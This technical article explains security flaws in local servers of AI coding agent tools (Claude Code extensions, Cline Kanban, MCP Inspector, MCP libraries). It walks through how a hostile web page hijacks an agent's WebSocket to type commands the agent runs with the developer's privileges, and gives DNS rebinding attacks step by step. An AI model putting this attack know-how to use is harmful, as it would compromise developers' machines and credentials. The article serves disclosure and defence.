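# Basic web security failures in AI agent tools: WebSocket origin checks, database access rules and API key storage

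## Background: origins, WebSockets, database rules and API keys

An agent tool is software that lets a language model take actions such as running commands, calling online services or editing files. Programmers adopted these tools quickly in 2025 and 2026, and many shipped without security controls that web developers have known about for years. Some start a server on the user's own computer that accepts connections from any web page. Others keep their data in an online database that accepts requests from anyone, or store the secret keys to paid services in plain text files.

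A developer might start a coding agent in the morning and leave it running all day with a browser open beside it. The agent can read and change the project's files. It also has a shell, a text interface for giving commands to the operating system, so it can run most of what the developer could run. *Hijacking the Agent* (Layani, 2026), a white paper on one coding agent from the security company Oasis Security, adds that the agent can reach code repositories and cloud services, and that its commands run with the developer's full user privileges, including the keys to remote servers and the connection to the company network. Agents that work as personal assistants often have logins to messaging accounts too. Nearly all agents have a key to a paid model service, because the language model usually runs on someone else's computers.

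An agent would be of little use without this access, but the access also lets anyone who can give the agent instructions do roughly what the developer can do.

The agent's control panel is often a separate program, such as a browser tab or a code editor extension, that needs to send the agent instructions and receive its output. Commonly, the agent starts a small server on the laptop, and the panel connects to it over loopback. Mozilla's *Local network access*, a reference page for web developers, defines a loopback address as one that only the local device can reach. The usual one is 127.0.0.1, also known as localhost, which on every machine refers to that machine itself. Only programs on the laptop can connect to the server, but the browser is one of them, and it runs code from every site the developer visits.

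### Origins and what browsers block

Browsers separate the code of different sites by origin, which is the scheme, host and port a web page was loaded from. The World Wide Web Consortium's *Same Origin Policy* gives an example of two pages with different origins. The page at `http://example.com/doc.html` has the origin (http, example.com, 80), while `https://example.com/target.html` has the origin (https, example.com, 443). The path after the host is not part of the origin. A control panel at `http://127.0.0.1:8080` has a different origin from `http://localhost:8080`, even though both addresses normally lead to the same program, because browsers compare the text of the host rather than the machine it refers to.

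The same-origin policy is the set of browser rules that keeps scripts from one origin away from the data of another. Its details vary between browser functions, but web.dev's developer guide *same origin policy* describes the general rule that a page may embed material from another origin but not read it. For example, a news site can display a picture from a photo service, but its script cannot read a visitor's inbox on a webmail site. The policy mostly restricts reading, so a script can often still send a simple request to another origin, and the request may have effects there even though the script never sees the reply. Attacks that exploit this are called cross-site request forgery (CSRF).

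Servers can use Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS) to relax the policy and let other sites read their data. web.dev's *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)* describes the exchange. The browser adds an Origin header to the request, giving the scheme, host and port of the requesting page. To allow access, the server includes an Access-Control-Allow-Origin header in its reply, with either that origin or an asterisk for any origin. The browser then passes the reply to the script, or withholds it if the header is missing. If a plain web form could not send the request, the browser first sends a separate preflight request to check whether the server allows it, and sends the real request only if it does.

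By default, browsers stop scripts from other origins from reading a server's responses, even if the server's author never considered those origins. This default matters most when the browser can reach something that the attacker cannot. A post on the blog Educated Guesswork describes a server that relies only on a firewall, not cookies, to control access. If browsers let any script read across origins, a hostile page open on a computer inside the firewall could collect the server's data and send it out. The same risk applies to a server on loopback, which only programs on the same computer can reach.

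### The WebSocket handshake

CORS does not cover WebSockets. A WebSocket is a lasting two-way connection between a client and a server, opened by an HTTP request. Agent tools can use one to send the agent's output as it arrives over minutes or hours, and to let the user interrupt. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011), the Internet Engineering Task Force standard RFC 6455, sets out how the connection works.

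| Line from the browser | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `GET /chat HTTP/1.1` | Starts an ordinary web request, here for the service at the path `/chat` |
| `Host: server.example.com` | Names the host that the browser means to reach |
| `Upgrade: websocket` | Asks to switch from HTTP to a WebSocket |
| `Connection: Upgrade` | Marks the request as one for a change of protocol |
| `Sec-WebSocket-Key` | Carries 16 random bytes in text form, new for each connection |
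| `Origin: http://example.com` | Gives the origin of the page whose script wants the connection |
| `Sec-WebSocket-Protocol: chat, superchat` | Lists the message formats that the client can use, in order of preference |
| `Sec-WebSocket-Version: 13` | Gives the version of the protocol, which is always 13 |

A server that accepts the request replies with status code 101, "Switching Protocols", and a header called Sec-WebSocket-Accept. The server computes the header's value by joining the browser's key to a fixed string from the standard, hashing the result with SHA-1 and encoding the hash as text. The browser makes the same calculation and drops the connection if the values differ.

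The calculation shows only that the program at the other end has read the request and understands WebSockets. This prevents a web page from opening a WebSocket to, say, a mail server. The key does not work as a password, because the fixed string is public and any WebSocket server can give the right answer to any client. Once the values match, either side can send messages at any time.

Suppose a script on a hostile site's page tries to open a WebSocket connection to the agent's server on the laptop. The browser sends the handshake. As Layani explains, it makes no preflight request and does not check the reply for an Access-Control-Allow-Origin header. If the server answers with code 101, the hostile script can read and write on the connection as freely as the tool's own panel. The Host line is correct, the version is 13 and the key is fresh. Of the eight lines, only the Origin line must differ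 from what the panel would have sent. The browser fills in that line and the script cannot alter it, so the server can reliably identify which site is calling, but only if its code checks the Origin line.

If a developer forgets about CORS, other sites therefore still cannot read the server's responses, but if the developer forgets to check the Origin header on WebSocket connections, any site can use the server.

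### What the standard asks of servers

Fette and Melnikov warned that a server that does not validate the origin "will accept connections from anywhere". They advised that servers meant only for certain sites SHOULD verify that the Origin header names an origin they expect, and SHOULD respond to any other origin with status code 403, "Forbidden".

The capitalized words have fixed meanings in these standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD allows exceptions when the developer understands the consequences. For example, a public stock ticker may legitimately want to serve every page on the web. But using SHOULD also means that the standard doesn't absolutely require developers to check origins. The wording is weaker still in the step-by-step handshake instructions, where a server MAY consider the origin when deciding whether to accept a connection.

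For years only the server made this decision, but in 2026 browser makers began adding their own check. Chrome 147, released on 7 April 2026, shows a permission prompt when a site tries to open a WebSocket to a local address (Chrome for Developers, *Chrome 147*, 2026). Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), the engineers' proposal for the change, explains that local WebSockets face many of the same attacks as other local requests, which already had a prompt. The change doesn't cover WebView, which Android apps use to display web pages. Firefox followed with version 154. Brinkmann (2026) reported its release on 18 August in *Firefox 154.0 is out with improved protections, local backups and translations*. WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari, was further behind. In July 2026, Gower (2026) was still proposing code for the basic check in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident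 permission stub*.

The prompts help, and in the master's thesis *Local Network Access Standard*, van Ieperen (2026) judged them effective against traditional DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the address behind a domain name so that a browser treats a local service as part of the attacker's site. But they leave the server unrepaired and pass its decision to a user, who sees a question about local devices and may well click yes. Some legitimate sites will trigger the same prompt, since Chromium engineers counted local WebSocket connections on roughly 0.1% of page loads and noted that sites use them to detect fraud. Throughout 2025 and the first months of 2026, the standard release of Chrome had no such prompt for WebSockets, so a page could attempt a connection without showing the user anything.

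### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. An agent's server could authenticate its control panel with a token, a secret string that grants access to whoever presents it, and then authorise the panel to read the agent's output but not to start new commands. A server can get one right and the other wrong, for example by identifying every caller correctly but letting all of them do everything.

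An origin check does neither job fully. It identifies the page behind a browser's request, and it works only because the browser reports that origin accurately. A program outside the browser can put any origin in the header or omit it, and Fette and Melnikov warn server authors to expect this. They do not prescribe an authentication method, so a server may use any method available to an ordinary web server, such as cookies or a password.

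A cookie is a piece of text that a site stores in the browser, often as proof that the user has logged in. The browser attaches it to later requests automatically. Schneider, in *Cross-Site WebSocket Hijacking (CSWSH)*, points out that browsers may correctly send login data with a WebSocket handshake too. Unless the cookie's settings limit it to requests from the same site, a hostile page can then use a session that the user opened elsewhere. The server receives a valid login, but the login doesn't show which page is using it, so a server that relies on such cookies also needs the origin check. A token that the hostile page cannot learn would stop both the page and the program outside the browser.

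### Hosted databases and API keys

In the older design of a web application, the browser talks to an application server, and only that server talks to the database. Code on the server decides which records each visitor gets. Hosting services such as Supabase let developers leave out the application server. The script in the page queries the database directly through a web interface, using a key that the developer publishes in the page's code. Any visitor can find this key, which is harmless by design because it only identifies the project. The data has to be protected by row-level security, a set of database rules that decide which rows each caller may read or change. If the developer never sets up those rules, the public key can give access to whole tables. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this, since an attacker can send the query without a browser. The site looks the same with or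 without the rules, because the page only requests the rows it needs.

An API key in the more usual sense is a secret, although developers use the same name for both kinds. A program sends the key to identify itself to a service, which then bills or authorises the account the key belongs to. Unless the owner has set further limits, the service checks only that the key is valid, so a copy works from any computer. Theft is also hard to notice because the owner still has the key, and the first sign may be a bill. The owner can then revoke the key and issue a new one, but this does not undo what the thief has already done. An agent needs its keys whenever it runs, and the easiest place to put them is a plain text file in the user's home directory, where an infostealer (malware that copies passwords, tokens and other secrets from an infected computer) can read them. Operating systems offer encrypted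 storage for secrets, but it takes more work to use.

### How researchers name and score flaws

The Common Weakness Enumeration is a catalogue of types of software flaw, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. Its entry *CWE-1385*, "Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets", covers any product that uses a WebSocket but does not properly verify that the source of the data or communication is valid. Attacks on this weakness are called cross-site WebSocket hijacking. They are worse than ordinary request forgery because the attacker's page can read the replies as well as send messages. The remedies MITRE lists include checking the Origin header during the handshake and requiring authentication before the connection opens.

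The word "properly" matters in that definition because the class includes checks that exist but fail. GCVE's *CWE-1385*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 77 flaws of this class, including one in Bokeh, a tool for interactive charts. Bokeh compared the caller's host with a list of permitted hosts, but stopped comparing when it reached the end of the permitted name. An attacker could therefore pass the check by adding their own domain to the end of a permitted name.

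The mistake is also older than agent tools. MITRE dates Schneider's article to 2013 and published its own entry in 2022. Three of the five examples in the entry are servers on 127.0.0.1 from which a web page could steal a developer's code. One of them used a random port number, which did not prevent the attack.

A CVE number identifies one flaw in one product, while a CWE number identifies a kind of flaw. A CVE number contains a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2026-109330. The record for that flaw in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* dates from 12 October 2026 and concerns Network-AI, a tool for running groups of agents. Its dashboard listened on loopback and checked neither the origin nor a token, so a hostile web page could read the agents' roles and task descriptions. Version 5.15.2 fixed the flaw.

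The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, with scores of 9 and above counting as critical. The base score combines how hard the attack is with how much damage it can do. It leaves out how many people use the product and whether anyone has attacked it. Two flaws on GCVE's list, one in Vitest, a testing tool for programmers, and the other in IBM's Verify Identity Access, have identical ratings for difficulty. An attacker can exploit either one over a network, with little complexity and no account, if a user does something such as visiting a page. The Vitest flaw is rated critical and the IBM flaw moderate, because a page that connected to Vitest could run commands on the programmer's computer, while the IBM flaw is recorded as causing only a limited loss of secrecy and integrity. Flaws in agent tools tend to be closer in severity to the Vitest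 flaw. Layani reports a score of 9.7 for a coding agent whose local server had no origin check, and one of the connections on that server led straight to the agent's terminal.

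## Claude Code's editor extensions and Cline Kanban: local servers with no check

Two widely used coding agents shipped with local WebSocket servers that checked neither the caller's origin nor a token. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code's editor extensions in June 2025. A web page that connected to that server could mostly just read. A similar flaw in a task board for the open-source agent Cline became public in May 2026, and it let a web page type instructions to an agent that was ready to carry them out.

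### Claude Code's editor extensions

Claude Code can run in a terminal while the developer has the code open in an editor such as Visual Studio Code (VS Code). An editor extension connects the two. According to Anthropic's documentation, the extension runs a local server that the terminal program uses to show proposed changes in the editor, read the text the developer has selected and ask the editor to run notebook code. The server follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. Under MCP, a client can ask a server for a list of its tools and then call them by name. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) points out that the MCP specification provides for other kinds of connection, but the extension used a WebSocket on loopback.

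Before the fix, any client could connect to the server. Its port number changed, but a script on a hostile page could try one port after another until the server answered. Current versions pick a port at random between 10000 and 65535, a range of about 55,500. Once connected, the script could list the server's tools and call them. In a demonstration, the Datadog researchers read a file they had placed on the victim's computer, and they note that an attacker could have read a file of cloud credentials instead. The script could also run inside an advertisement, so the victim didn't have to visit a suspicious site.

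Chrome's permission prompt for local requests did not yet protect users. It was still in opt-in testing and did not cover WebSockets (Chrome for Developers, 2025).

How much a web page could do depended on the editor. Anthropic's advisory of 23 June 2025, listed in OSV as *Claude Code Improper Authorization via websocket connections from arbitrary origins* (2025), describes two families of editors separately.

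| Editors | Affected versions | Fixed in | What a hostile page could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code and editors built on it, such as Cursor and Windsurf | 0.2.116 to 1.0.23 | 1.0.24 | Read any file, list the open files, follow the user's selections and the editor's error reports, and run notebook code in a limited case |
| JetBrains editors, such as IntelliJ and PyCharm | 0.1.1 to 0.1.8 (beta) | 0.1.9 | List the open files and syntax errors, and follow the user's selections |

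The limited case involved Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix text with short pieces of code the reader can run one at a time. A web page could run code only if the developer had a notebook open and accepted a malicious prompt. In current versions, the extension adds the proposed code to the end of the notebook, VS Code scrolls to it, and the developer chooses Execute or Cancel. If the developer cancels or dismisses the question, nothing runs.

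The Datadog researchers correctly say the flaw could allow remote command execution, but that risk is easy to overestimate. For most users, file reading was the bigger danger, because it needed no consent and a single file of keys could give the attacker access to other accounts.

Published severity scores for the flaw differ because they use different versions of the CVSS scoring system. OSV lists 8.8 (high) under CVSS 4, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) lists 9.3 (critical) under CVSS 3.1. CVSS 4 has, for example, a separate entry for conditions that must already hold on the victim's system, and the advisory marks such a condition as present.

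Anthropic released the fix on 13 June 2025, ten days before the advisory. The Datadog researchers compared the code before and after the fix and found that the essential change was a new random token, which the extension now generates each time it starts. The extension writes the token to a lock file in the user's Claude folder, with permissions that let only that user read it. The terminal program reads the file and sends the token in a header of the WebSocket handshake. A web page can't read the file, and even if it had the token, it couldn't send it this way, because browsers don't let scripts add their own headers to a WebSocket handshake.

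The connection is still unencrypted. MITRE lists encryption among the remedies for missing origin validation, but Anthropic argues that it would add nothing here because any process that can capture the traffic can also read the token from the lock file. That seems right for a connection that never leaves the computer.

The extension updates itself, but users had to restart the editor before the new version took effect. Anthropic also withdrew the vulnerable versions from the extension stores.

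### Cline Kanban

Cline Kanban lets developers manage coding agents on a kanban board, which shows work as cards arranged in columns. The developer creates tasks in a browser tab, assigns them to the agent and watches the results. According to OSV's *Cline Kanban Server has a Cross-Origin WebSocket Hijacking Vulnerability* (2026), developers could start it with the plain `cline` command, so some may have had it running without specifically asking for the board.

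The board's server always listened on port 3484 of the loopback address, so a hostile page didn't need to search for the port. The server had three WebSocket endpoints, which are separate paths that a client can connect to.

| Endpoint | Purpose | What a hostile page could do |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace state | Sends the board a full snapshot of the workspace, then live updates | Read project paths, task descriptions, git branch names and the developer's chat with the agent |
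| Terminal input and output | Shows the agent's output and passes on what the developer types | Type into the agent's terminal |
| Session control | Manages running tasks | Stop a task |

Layani writes in the white paper that the server had no authentication. Any program that sent a valid handshake got full use of the endpoint.

To type into a terminal, a client had to supply the session's task and workspace identifiers. An outside page would not normally have these identifiers, but while an agent session was running, the workspace endpoint sent every connected client an update containing both. A hostile script could therefore connect to that endpoint, wait for an update and use the identifiers to open the terminal endpoint. It could then send a line of text followed by a carriage return, the character that the Enter key produces. The agent would receive the line as the developer's next message.

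The text could be a plain English request to run a command, which the agent would run with the developer's privileges. OSV describes a demonstration page that made the agent open a dialog box on a Mac as proof, then kept watching for new sessions to hijack. The page could not make the agent run commands without a running session, but it could still read the workspace. In an interview for TechNadu's *How a Cline Vulnerability Exposed a Growing AI Agent Security Gap*, Layani said a real attacker might steal cloud credentials or install a malicious MCP component to keep access.

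Many coding agents ask the developer to approve each command before running it. Cline's "bypass permissions" setting was on by default, so its agent could run shell commands and change files without asking. This is convenient for a task board, where developers hand over several tasks and come back later. But it also removed the approval request, which was the only remaining chance for a person to notice and refuse an unexpected command once the server had accepted the hostile page's connection.

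Layani recommends switching the setting off, which would have helped, but perhaps less than it seems. The terminal endpoint passed on whatever a client typed, so if the agent asked for approval in that terminal, a hostile page might have been able to type the answer.

An attack would also have been hard to spot afterwards. The server didn't log the origin of its connections, and the injected text looked the same as the developer's own typing. Security software on the laptop would have shown the agent starting a shell command, which is routine for a coding agent.

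Layani reports that the attack worked in Chrome, Firefox and Arc. But Chrome 147, released a month before the white paper appeared on 7 May 2026, had added a prompt that gave users another chance to stop it. Edge, Brave and Opera are among the other browsers with the same restriction, according to Visualware, a company whose connection tests were affected by the change. Firefox users had no such protection until August.

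There is no sign that anyone used the flaw in a real attack in the weeks after it became public. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-44211* (2026), includes a 3 June assessment by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that put exploitation at the proof-of-concept stage, meaning that a working demonstration was public but the agency had no evidence of attacks.

Layani scores the Cline flaw at 9.7, while OSV and GitLab's *CVE-2026-44211* (2026) list 9.6; both scores are critical. Under CVSS 3.1, the ratings behind Cline's 9.6 and Claude Code's 9.3 differ only in that the Cline flaw also let an attacker interrupt the victim's work. Both flaws get the highest rating for loss of integrity, even though a page attacking Claude Code could run code only if the user had a notebook open and gave consent, while a page attacking Cline needed only a running task.

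### Which version of Cline fixed the flaw

Layani tested version 0.1.59 of the Kanban package and reported the flaw to Cline before publishing. Cline fixed it in version 0.1.66, according to *Cross the Cline* (Layani, 2026). That post was published on 7 May and updated on 21 May, so the fix was available by 21 May at the latest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents* quotes Layani saying the Cline team "responded very quickly after the disclosure".

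Several public databases nevertheless kept reporting no fix. The advisory of 8 May listed every version of `cline` up to 2.13.0 as affected and gave no patched version. The official CVE record of 1 June mentioned no patch either, and in mid-June GitLab still told its users there was no solution. But Snyk's *Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets Affecting kanban package, versions &lt;0.1.66* (2026), published on 3 June, recommended upgrading to 0.1.66.

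Much of the confusion comes from the package names. The flaw and the fix were both in `kanban`, a separate package that the `cline` program uses. Snyk filed its entry under `kanban`, while the other databases filed theirs under `cline`. A team that scanned its software for the `cline` entry could therefore get a warning that listed no fix, even if it had already installed the fixed version of `kanban`. Developers had to check their `kanban` version to be sure they had the fix.

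VPNCentral's *Critical Cline AI agent flaw lets websites hijack local developer sessions* reports, citing Cline's changelog, that version 0.1.66 added origin and host checks. The advisory recommends an origin check, a random token for every WebSocket connection, and authentication of clients that connect to the terminal.

### How to check a connection

A local server can make both checks in a few lines. This example uses the address of Cline's board.

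```
when the server starts:
    allowed_origins = ["http://127.0.0.1:3484"]
    token = 32 bytes from a secure random generator, written as text

when a client asks to open a WebSocket, on any endpoint:
    if the Origin header is missing,
       or is not exactly equal to an entry in allowed_origins:
        refuse with status 403 and stop
    if the client's token is missing, or is not equal to token:
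        refuse with status 403 and stop
    accept with status 101
```

The server has to run the checks before it accepts the handshake. Cline's server sent its snapshot of the workspace as soon as a connection opened, so a check on the client's first message would have come too late to protect that data. The server also has to run the checks on every endpoint. If Cline had protected only the terminal, a hostile page could still have read the developer's chat with the agent. If users sometimes open the panel at `localhost`, the list of allowed origins needs a second entry for that origin.

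The check must compare the whole origin. If it only tests whether the header contains or starts with a trusted name, an attacker can bypass it, as with Bokeh's check.

| Origin header | Contains `127.0.0.1` | Starts with `http://127.0.0.1` | Equals `http://127.0.0.1:3484` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `http://127.0.0.1:3484` (the board) | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| `https://attacker.example` | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
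| `http://127.0.0.1.attacker.example` | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| `http://127.0.0.1:8000` (another local page) | Accept | Accept | Refuse |

The third address belongs to whoever owns `attacker.example`, even though it starts with familiar numbers. The fourth is on the developer's computer but comes from a different program, possibly a half-finished website that loads scripts from elsewhere. The *HTML5 Security Cheat Sheet*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, gives a similar example for messages between web pages, in which a check for `.owasp.org` anywhere in the origin also accepts `www.owasp.org.attacker.com`.

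A substring test can also fail in the other direction. MITRE's entry for CVE-2018-6651 describes a gaming client that accepted an origin if its hostname was a substring of the permitted one, so an attacker needed a hostname that was a fragment of the real address rather than an extension of it.

In its guide to secure programming in Go, Checkmarx compares the whole Origin header with the address in the request's Host header instead of a fixed list, and refuses the connection with status 403 if they differ. This saves the developer from listing addresses, and it would have stopped an ordinary hostile page from reaching either agent. But it fails under DNS rebinding, where both headers name the attacker's site and so match, while a fixed list would still reject that site.

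### Why the server also needs a token

An origin check works only against web pages, because other programs can forge the `Origin` header. A program that sends `http://127.0.0.1:3484` as its origin would pass the first check in the example.

This matters less for a server on loopback than for a public website, because malware running under the developer's account can read files and run commands without using the agent. But other users of a shared computer can also reach its loopback address, and so can a program in a sandbox that blocks access to files but not to the local network. If the developer opens the server to other computers, for example to use the board from a tablet, programs on those computers can send false headers too. A random token stops all of these callers unless they can get a copy of it.

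This also explains why version 4 of OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, an older edition, requires that applications not use the Origin header for authentication or access control decisions, which at first seems to forbid the origin check. The header can be a good reason to refuse a request, but it is never enough reason to accept one.

The tool also has to get the token to its panel without giving it to anyone else. Claude Code can use a file and a header because the client is a terminal program. Cline's board runs in a browser, where scripts can't freely read local files or add a header to the WebSocket handshake. The advisory therefore suggests that the board receive the token when its page loads and include it in the address of each WebSocket connection. The same-origin policy prevents other websites from reading the page and the token in it.

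A program outside the browser could still load the board's page and find the token there. The tool could prevent this by opening the browser itself at an address that contains the token, and refusing to serve the page to requests that lack the token. Addresses tend to end up in browser histories and logs, so changing the token every time the server starts helps. Layani told TechNadu that every local server should require a unique, short-lived token.

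Developers can test for the missing check quickly. Y-Security's *Testing WebSockets* (2024), a copy of a chapter from OWASP's Web Security Testing Guide, tells testers to connect to the server with a separate WebSocket client. If the server accepts the connection, it may not be checking the origin. Both Claude Code's extension and Cline's board would have accepted the test client. WebSockets do not handle authorisation, so the guide says to test it separately. Schneider now refers readers to OWASP's WebSocket Security Cheat Sheet for advice on preventing the attack.

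A token doesn't help if the server treats it as optional, as Cline's next flaw of this kind showed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59723* (2026), which Spain's national cybersecurity institute published on 8 July, describes a flaw in the Hub dashboard, a different server that developers start with `cline dashboard`. The dashboard had no origin check either. It supported a secret, but accepted connections without one if the developer hadn't set it and the server listened only on 127.0.0.1. A hostile page could read the workspace, change MCP and model provider settings, and trigger commands if the developer had configured a model. Cline fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 8.8, in version 3.0.30.

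## MCP Inspector and the MCP libraries: DNS rebinding and the Host header

A web page can attack a local server with a single ordinary web request, without a WebSocket, if the server acts on requests without checking who sent them. In 2025, researchers found this flaw in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers. It let a web page start any program on the developer's computer. In December 2025, the maintainers of the official MCP libraries, which many developers use to build their servers, disclosed that the libraries left a defence against DNS rebinding switched off.

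### How a web page could start programs through MCP Inspector

Developers use Inspector to call the tools of an MCP server they are writing by hand and look at the replies. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, a post for the security company Oligo, describes Inspector's two parts. One is a page that the developer opens in a browser. The other is a proxy, a small local server that passes messages between that page and the MCP server under test. Some developers may have run Inspector without choosing it, because the quickstart instructions for the official Python library included running the `mcp dev` command, which starts Inspector automatically.

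The proxy needed to be able to start programs because many MCP servers don't listen on a network port. Instead, the client starts the server as a program on the same computer and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). To test such a server, the Inspector page sent the proxy a request containing a command and its arguments, and the proxy ran the command.

Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did this for any request that reached it, without requiring a token or checking the Origin header. A hostile page could therefore send such a request with a command of the attacker's choice. The same-origin policy could stop the page from reading the reply, but by then the command had already run. This is cross-site request forgery that leads to remote code execution. The command ran with the developer's privileges and could, for example, read any API keys in the developer's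 MCP configuration files.

In Lumelsky's demonstration, the page sent its request to 0.0.0.0 instead of 127.0.0.1. A server that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on every network address the computer has, but on Linux and macOS, a request sent to 0.0.0.0 goes back to the same computer. Browsers' existing controls on local requests did not cover this address, and Lumelsky reports that Chromium and Firefox still had this gap in June 2025. The attack also worked through DNS rebinding.

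OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) lists a severity of 9.4 (critical). The flaw in Claude Code's editor extensions scored 8.8 on the same version of the scale. To be attacked through Inspector, a developer only had to visit a malicious page while Inspector was running. The attacker didn't need an open notebook, a running task or a click on an approval button.

The official advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), attributes the flaw to a lack of authentication between Inspector's page and its proxy. It credits Rémy Marot of Tenable, another security company. Oligo reported the flaw on 18 April 2025 and learned from Anthropic that another researcher had already reported it on 26 March. The advisory followed on 13 June, about eleven weeks after the first report.

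Version 0.14.1 added a list of allowed origins and a session token, which Inspector now uses by default. Lumelsky writes that the origin check completely blocks attacks from public websites. The token also protects against forged Origin headers, which mattered because Oligo found Inspector proxies that anyone on the internet could reach. Browsers omit the Origin header from many plain GET requests, such as those for a page or picture, so an origin check that accepts requests without the header needs to be combined with a token.

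Neither control helps if the attacker's script runs inside Inspector's own page. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package* describes a second flaw from 2025 that allowed this. If a developer connected Inspector to a hostile MCP server, the server could return a redirect address that injected a script into the page. The script had the right origin and could use the proxy to run commands. Version 0.16.6 fixed the flaw by validating the address.

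### DNS rebinding step by step

The same-origin policy compares host names, but browsers connect to numeric addresses. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name into an address, and DNS rebinding exploits the domain owner's ability to change that address at any time.

Suppose a developer runs an MCP server without authentication at 127.0.0.1, port 8000. An attacker owns the domain `recipes.example` and runs its DNS server.

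1. **First lookup.** The developer opens `http://recipes.example:8000`, perhaps through a link or an advertisement. The browser looks up the name, and the attacker's DNS server replies with 203.0.113.10, the address of the attacker's web server. The reply has a cache time of one second, so the browser should soon discard it.
2. **The page loads.** The page's origin is (http, recipes.example, 8000). The attacker has to use port 8000 because the port is part of the origin and must match the local server's.
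3. **Second lookup.** The page's script waits, then sends a request to `http://recipes.example:8000/mcp`. The browser's stored answer has expired, so it looks up the name again. This time the attacker's DNS server replies with 127.0.0.1.
4. **The request arrives.** The browser connects to port 8000 on the developer's own computer. The scheme, host and port are the same as the page's, so the browser sends no preflight request and lets the script read the reply.

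Browsers may keep a DNS answer for longer than the DNS server specifies, in which case the script can simply keep trying. The local server then receives a request that begins like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: recipes.example:8000
Origin: http://recipes.example:8000
Content-Type: application/json
```

In a DNS rebinding attack, the Host header contains the attacker's domain instead of the `127.0.0.1:8000` or `localhost:8000` that a legitimate client would send. The browser sets this header from the request's URL, and a script can't change it. If the attacker's script used 127.0.0.1 in the URL, the Host header would be correct, but the request would be cross-origin and the same-origin policy would apply again. The server can therefore stop rebinding by checking the Host header against a short list of its own names and refusing all other requests.

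Binding the server to loopback doesn't help, because the connection comes from the browser on the developer's own computer.

Rebinding is particularly useful against MCP servers, whose messages are in a data format called JSON. A page that sends a request labelled as JSON to another origin normally triggers a preflight, but after rebinding it doesn't. The attacker's script can also read the replies, so it can list the server's tools, call one and base its next step on the result.

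A server needs to check the Origin header as well as the Host header. According to the GCVE entry for dynoxide, a program with a local MCP server, a web page can send a simple request (one that needs no preflight) directly to 127.0.0.1. The Host header in that request is correct, and only the Origin header is wrong.

| Source of a POST request | Host header | Origin header |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's own control panel | `127.0.0.1:8000` | `http://127.0.0.1:8000` |
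| A hostile page that addresses 127.0.0.1 directly | `127.0.0.1:8000` | `http://recipes.example:8000` |
| A hostile page after DNS rebinding | `recipes.example:8000` | `http://recipes.example:8000` |
| A client outside the browser, such as Claude Code | `127.0.0.1:8000` | None |

A fixed list of origins would catch both hostile requests in this table. But after rebinding, the browser treats a GET request from the page as same-origin and usually sends no Origin header with it, though it always sends a Host header. Servers that accept clients like Claude Code must allow requests without an Origin header, so checking the Host header protects them more reliably against rebinding.

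Rebinding can also defeat a token if the server sends it to anyone who loads the page. The advisory suggests that Cline's board receives its token when its page loads. If so, a hostile script could use rebinding to load that page as if it were part of the script's own site, then copy the token. The server has to check the Host header before it serves the page as well as when a client opens a connection.

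A login cookie helps protect against DNS rebinding because the browser stores cookies by host name and would not send a cookie for `localhost` with a request to `recipes.example`. Encryption would also hinder the attack, since the local server would not have a valid certificate for the attacker's domain, but local servers rarely use encryption.

### The MCP libraries and Playwright

MCP's official libraries handle the protocol so that developers can focus on their own tools. An unsafe default in a library therefore affects many servers whose developers may never have heard of DNS rebinding.

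On 2 December 2025 the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published records for flaws in two of these libraries. *CVE-2025-66414 Detail* reports that the TypeScript library's protection against DNS rebinding was off by default. If a developer ran an HTTP server on localhost without authentication and left the protection off, a hostile website could call the server's tools and read its data. *CVE-2025-66416 Detail* describes the same problem in the Python library. Servers that used stdio were not vulnerable, because a browser cannot connect to a program's standard input.

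Microsoft's Playwright MCP server, which lets an agent operate a web browser, had a similar flaw, but it lacked the check altogether. VulnCheck's *Microsoft Playwright MCP Server &lt; 0.0.40 DNS Rebinding via Missing Origin Header* credits Jonathan Leitschuh with the discovery and says the server failed to validate the Origin header. Miggo's *CVE-2025-9611* explains that the fix compares the Host header with a configurable list of allowed hosts and rejects requests that don't match with status 403.

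| Software | Protection before the fix | Fixed in | Severity (CVSS 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector (CVE-2025-49596) | Absent | 0.14.1 | 9.4 |
| Playwright MCP server (CVE-2025-9611) | Absent | 0.0.40 | 7.2 |
| TypeScript library (CVE-2025-66414) | Available but off by default | 1.24.0 | 7.6 |
| Python library (CVE-2025-66416) | Available but off by default | 1.23.0 | 7.6 |

The libraries score lower than Inspector partly because an attack on them requires certain conditions on the victim's side, such as a server without authentication. The ratings also exclude damage beyond the server itself, although the actual damage depends on what the developer has built. An attacker gains very little from a server that looks up the weather but can take control of the computer through one that runs shell commands. Playwright's rating lists the possible loss of confidentiality as low, which may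 understate the danger if the agent's browser is logged in to the user's accounts.

Version 1.23.0 of the Python library turns on DNS rebinding protection for servers created with FastMCP, the library's simpler interface, when the host is 127.0.0.1 or localhost, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025). Developers who use the lower-level parts of the library directly still have to configure the protection themselves after upgrading.

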